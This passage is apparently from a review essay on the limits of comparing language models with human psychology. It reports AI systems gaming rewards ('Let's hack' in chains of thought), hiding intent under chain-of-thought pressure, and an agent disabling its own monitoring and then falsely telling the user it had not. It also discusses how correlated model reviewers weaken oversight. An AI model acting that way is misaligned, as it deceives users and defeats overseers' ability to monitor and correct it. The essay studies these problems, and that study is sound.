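About three-quarters of that gap appeared even when the model had no choice, whereas people who are forced to write an essay usually change their minds little. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may come from the essay's tone, since the essay is still in the context when the model gives its ratings. Cummins and colleagues found in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that an essay's tone affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) responded with new data in *Reply to Cummins et al* and said they had claimed only that the model mimics the human effect.

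Differences in the quality of the essays do not seem to explain the additional effect of choice. But GPT-4o could have learned this effect from psychology texts, because the importance of choice is among the best-known findings on attitude change.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this kind of learning. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after several actors all give the same wrong answer, and they repeat that answer about 37% of the time. Bose gave three models either the textbook task or a version with invented strings of symbols. The prompt either named the experiment or described a routine group task. When it neither named the experiment nor assigned a personality, all three models conformed less than 1% of the time. The table shows how often two of them conformed when the prompt named the experiment.

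| Model | Told to be agreeable? | Textbook lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 46.2% | 3.8% |

Bose's results with invented symbols are evidence against reading Llama's 46.2% as a replication of Asch. GPT-OSS sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines. The experiment's name may have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this by giving a task the wrong label, but has not yet done so.

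Testing a model on new scenarios does not by itself rule out that it learned a human-like bias from psychology texts. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. When the prompt named this framing effect, the difference in how often GPT-OSS chose the sure option between the gain and loss versions was 0.62 for the textbook scenario and 0.79 for a new one. A memorised result cannot explain the larger effect in the new scenario, but general knowledge of how framing experiments turn out could. When the prompt did not name the effect, it nearly disappeared in both scenarios. A careful test therefore needs a new scenario and a prompt that doesn't name the effect.

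Contamination from published studies in the training data does not explain every resemblance between models and people. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to identify the papers behind its experiments. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open models 0.11%. Recognising a study did not seem to affect how closely a model matched the human data. This is only moderate evidence against contamination, because a model can know a finding without knowing the paper's title.

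A model's failure on new materials also has more than one possible explanation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models no longer consistently matched people's moral judgements when the scenarios were reworded. But *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that familiarity and wording affect people's test results too, so a drop in a model's score does not prove that it had only memorised the answers.

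When a model shows a human effect, researchers can safely conclude only that it tends to respond that way to that kind of prompt. To support a claim about mechanism, they need an experiment that changes the supposed cause and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, as Cummins and colleagues did with authorship.

### Treating the chain of thought as private

Nobody else can hear a person's inner speech, so people have little reason to make it look good. The comparison can lead researchers to read a chain of thought the same way and to be reassured when it contains no bad intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the chain of thought a model's "internal reasoning". In earlier work, OpenAI found that reasoning models' chains of thought often contained explicit plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

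According to the same work, strong supervision of the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. Nobody can directly reward a person for the wording of a silent thought, but a training program can reward a model for the wording of its chain of thought, even by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

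Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system receives would probably have caught the problem. If 8% of examples contain the error, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The inspector would still have to know what to look for. An earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of examples, so a sample of 100 would include an affected example at most about 1% of the time. Redwood Research also suggests altering only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes, which software can do at scale.

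A model's chain of thought isn't private even when the reward system can't see it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers can also change the reasoning. Ryan at Redwood Research guesses that this indirect pressure has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents have. OpenAI has reported that its models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain.

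A model may also write out less of its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

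A stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of safety, especially because models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. How much weaker depends on whether training put optimization pressure on the chain of thought and whether the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

### Assuming that a false self-report is sincere

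Psychologists can usually assume that people who confabulate don't intend to deceive. A shopper, for example, has nothing to gain by lying about stockings. Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with such people is reasonable for a model that guesses "apple", but researchers cannot assume that every false report from a model is made in good faith. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour.

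A false report could be confabulation, sycophancy or deception. In deception, the model has the correct information but says something false because the user believing it serves some goal. The table shows how changes in the situation should affect a report under each explanation.

| Change | Confabulation | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model an accurate record of what it did | Report becomes accurate | Report may still follow the user's wishes | Report may stay false if the user cannot see the record |
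| Reverse what the user hopes to hear | Little change | Report reverses | Report changes only if that serves the goal |
| Remove any advantage from misleading the user | Little change | Little change | Report becomes accurate |

No single row of the table is decisive. An agent might correct itself when shown the record because it had lacked the information, or because it could no longer keep up the denial without being caught. Researchers therefore need to vary what the user can see as well as what the model can see.

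Reading a model's activations cannot by itself show that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues, discusses cases where a probe of the activations is more accurate about a fact than the model's output. Some researchers had concluded from such cases that models lie, but the paper identifies several ways the two can disagree. A probe may find information that the model did not use when it wrote its answer. To establish deception, researchers would have to show that the information influenced the false statement, for instance by altering the information's representation and seeing whether the statement changes.

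Some false reports fit none of the three explanations well. Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem is best understood as role play. A model may also misunderstand the system it is working on. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right.

Until someone runs tests like these, developers can use logs to establish that a model's report is false, but not why. They need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because giving a model better records will not stop it from deceiving.

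### Expecting self-control to run out

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolate gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource and called its exhaustion ego depletion. Applied to models, this idea would suggest that they follow instructions less well in long conversations because their restraint has worn down.

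The finding that using self-control on one task leaves people with less for the next has not held up well. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated 23 laboratories that tested 2,141 people. Those who had first done a task requiring self-control performed only 0.04 standard deviations worse on a second task, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a test of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06, also not statistically significant. Their data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size they had expected. An analysis that included the participants they had planned to exclude found a significant effect, but of only 0.08. These results give little support to the idea that a few minutes of effort can drain a resource needed for self-control, though the tasks were too short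 to rule out fatigue after longer effort.

The theory fits models even less well. A model's weights are fixed and the text determines its activations, so a rest would change nothing, and deleting the earlier text would remove that text's influence.

Long contexts can cause trouble through the text itself. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If one relevant token has a score s points higher than each of n irrelevant ones, its share is

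share = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If, for illustration, the relevant token scored 5 points above every other token, it would receive about 60% of the attention among 100 others but only 1.5% among 10,000. Models can learn to give relevant tokens a larger advantage, so a long context may do less harm than this. Other possible causes are the distance to the instruction, earlier mistakes that serve as examples to continue, and the small number of long texts in training.

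*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) can separate some of these causes because it keeps the underlying problem the same while varying the number of distracting items, their similarity to the relevant one, and whether the model must also do a second task, such as counting keywords. Researchers could test the resource theory itself by comparing two conversations of equal length and similar content, only one of which required the model to hold back many responses. The theory predicts worse performance after the conversation that required holding back. Without such evidence, the sensible remedies are to repeat the instruction near the end or to remove irrelevant text.

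### Treating human limits as ceilings

Even if shoppers cannot report that an item's position influenced their choice, models may one day be able to report such influences. The human limit may come from how people developed, rather than from something that constrains every system that describes itself. Comșa and Shanahan are sceptical about the elephant poem, but they do not rule out that models can introspect in more immediate ways than their lightweight definition of introspection requires.

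Developers can train a model on thousands of reports with known correct answers, which has greatly improved the detection of injected concepts. Psychologists have no comparable access to a person's brain, but researchers can measure a model's activations directly and sometimes find out what it represents when its report is wrong.

Human scores on memory tests are a poor guide to the limits of models, which can do much better or much worse than people. In a text version of a word-list test, Hou and colleagues found that models recalled an average of 13.5 out of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. The list was still in the models' context, so they could reread it instead of remembering it. Yet the models also wrongly recognised 28% of new words as belonging to the list, compared with 4% for people.

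Whether a limit applies to a model depends on its cause. If a model cannot report something because it never learned to, training may help, though perhaps only for the states included in the training. If the information never reaches the network, as with the sampling temperature, training can only improve the model's guesses from the text.

### Treating a model as one person

People's traits are stable enough that their answers to a personality questionnaire help predict their later behaviour. Researchers have given models the same questionnaires and described the results as the models' personalities or values. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for prior exposure to four popular questionnaires. On average, the models scored 0.94 out of 1 at matching items to the traits they measure. When told to aim for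 a particular score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

Matching items to traits is weak evidence of memorisation, since an item about being outgoing obviously measures extraversion. When models were asked to reproduce items from their numbers in the questionnaire, their answers were on average no closer to the originals than a generic description of the trait. Still, a score that a model can set on request is a poor measure of a fixed trait. People can also fake their answers to a questionnaire, but they usually have to work out how.

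Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as any trait. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills one. Aya-23, an open model, called diverting it permissible 2.8% of the time but chose to divert it 30.4% of the time. In a rephrased version set in the sky, the figure was 100%. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* also found frequent contradictions in models' factual claims about themselves.

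Bose found that one sentence in the prompt could reverse a framing effect. When the prompt named the framing experiment, GPT-OSS showed an effect of 0.62 on the textbook scenario. A sentence describing the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others changed this to −0.32, meaning that it gambled more over gains than over losses. Bose acknowledges that the sentence may have worked as an instruction instead of simulating a personality. But some tendencies were stable. For example, GPT-OSS showed almost no sunk-cost effect (persisting with a failing project because of what one has already spent) in any of 12 conditions.

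Repeated runs of one model also differ from a group of people. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. When Bose asked a model to estimate how many others shared its opinions and compared its estimates with other runs of the same model, it seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. This is probably because the runs agreed with one another far more than people would, while the model's estimates were only moderate.

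The same mistake could make oversight look safer than it is. Suppose five reviewers each miss a dangerous action 20% of the time. All five will miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model that always miss the same actions. The rate for real copies will usually be somewhere in between, so developers need to measure how often their errors coincide. They also need to report how a model behaves across the prompts it will receive in use, because a score from one prompt doesn't show how much its behavior varies.

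### What the comparison is still good for

The strongest argument for comparing models with people is that psychology supplies experimental designs and controls that can work even if models don't share the human mechanism. Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports with observers' guesses, and the same design can test whether a model has privileged access to its own internal states without assuming that it has a human mind. Ku and colleagues argue that cognitive science is useful here because its methods were developed to study systems whose inner workings were largely hidden.

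One of their examples uses the rules of probability. For any two events A and B, coherent judgements must satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Psychologists developed this test for people, but its standard comes from mathematics. The probabilities of two events, minus the probability of both and the probability of at least one, must total zero. If a model puts the chance of rain at 0.5, wind at 0.4, both at 0.3 and at least one at 0.8, the total is −0.2, so its judgements are incoherent regardless of what produced them. GPT-4's totals deviated systematically from zero, as people's do.

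Human data can also show whether an experiment is reliable enough to reveal a difference between people and models. *CogGym* repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. Their average answers matched the original human results with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the new participants, it would be harder to tell whether the model's poorer match came from noise in the original data.

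Experiments designed for people still need adapting for language models. In an experiment on favouring one's own group, Bose found that GPT-OSS refused to divide points between named groups 23.8% of the time, but only about 2% of the time after a sentence assigning it a personality. Comparing only the answers it gave would not separate a change in favouritism from a change in which requests it answered.

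The main alternative is to predict a model's behaviour from its training objective, as Thomas McCoy and colleagues did in *Embers of Autoregression*. Bayes' rule shows why models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Only one decoding of an enciphered message fits the input, so an ideal decoder would ignore how common that answer is in text. But suppose imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a wrong one by only 9 to 1, and the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. The right sentence then gets a probability of 9/(9 + 100), or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 showed the predicted pattern, decoding 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

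This approach avoids most of the errors above because it starts from something developers know about the model rather than from a resemblance to people. But the training objective doesn't determine which mechanism a model learns, and later training adds other objectives that are harder to analyse. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object when people dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity the models lack. Knowing the objective does not by itself show that a capacity is missing.

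Psychology and reasoning from the training objective work better together. The idea of testing whether a model judges an argument less strictly when told that it wrote the argument itself came from psychology, and it is hard to see how anyone would have reached it from next-token prediction alone. The training objective, in turn, provides a rival explanation that the experiment has to rule out.
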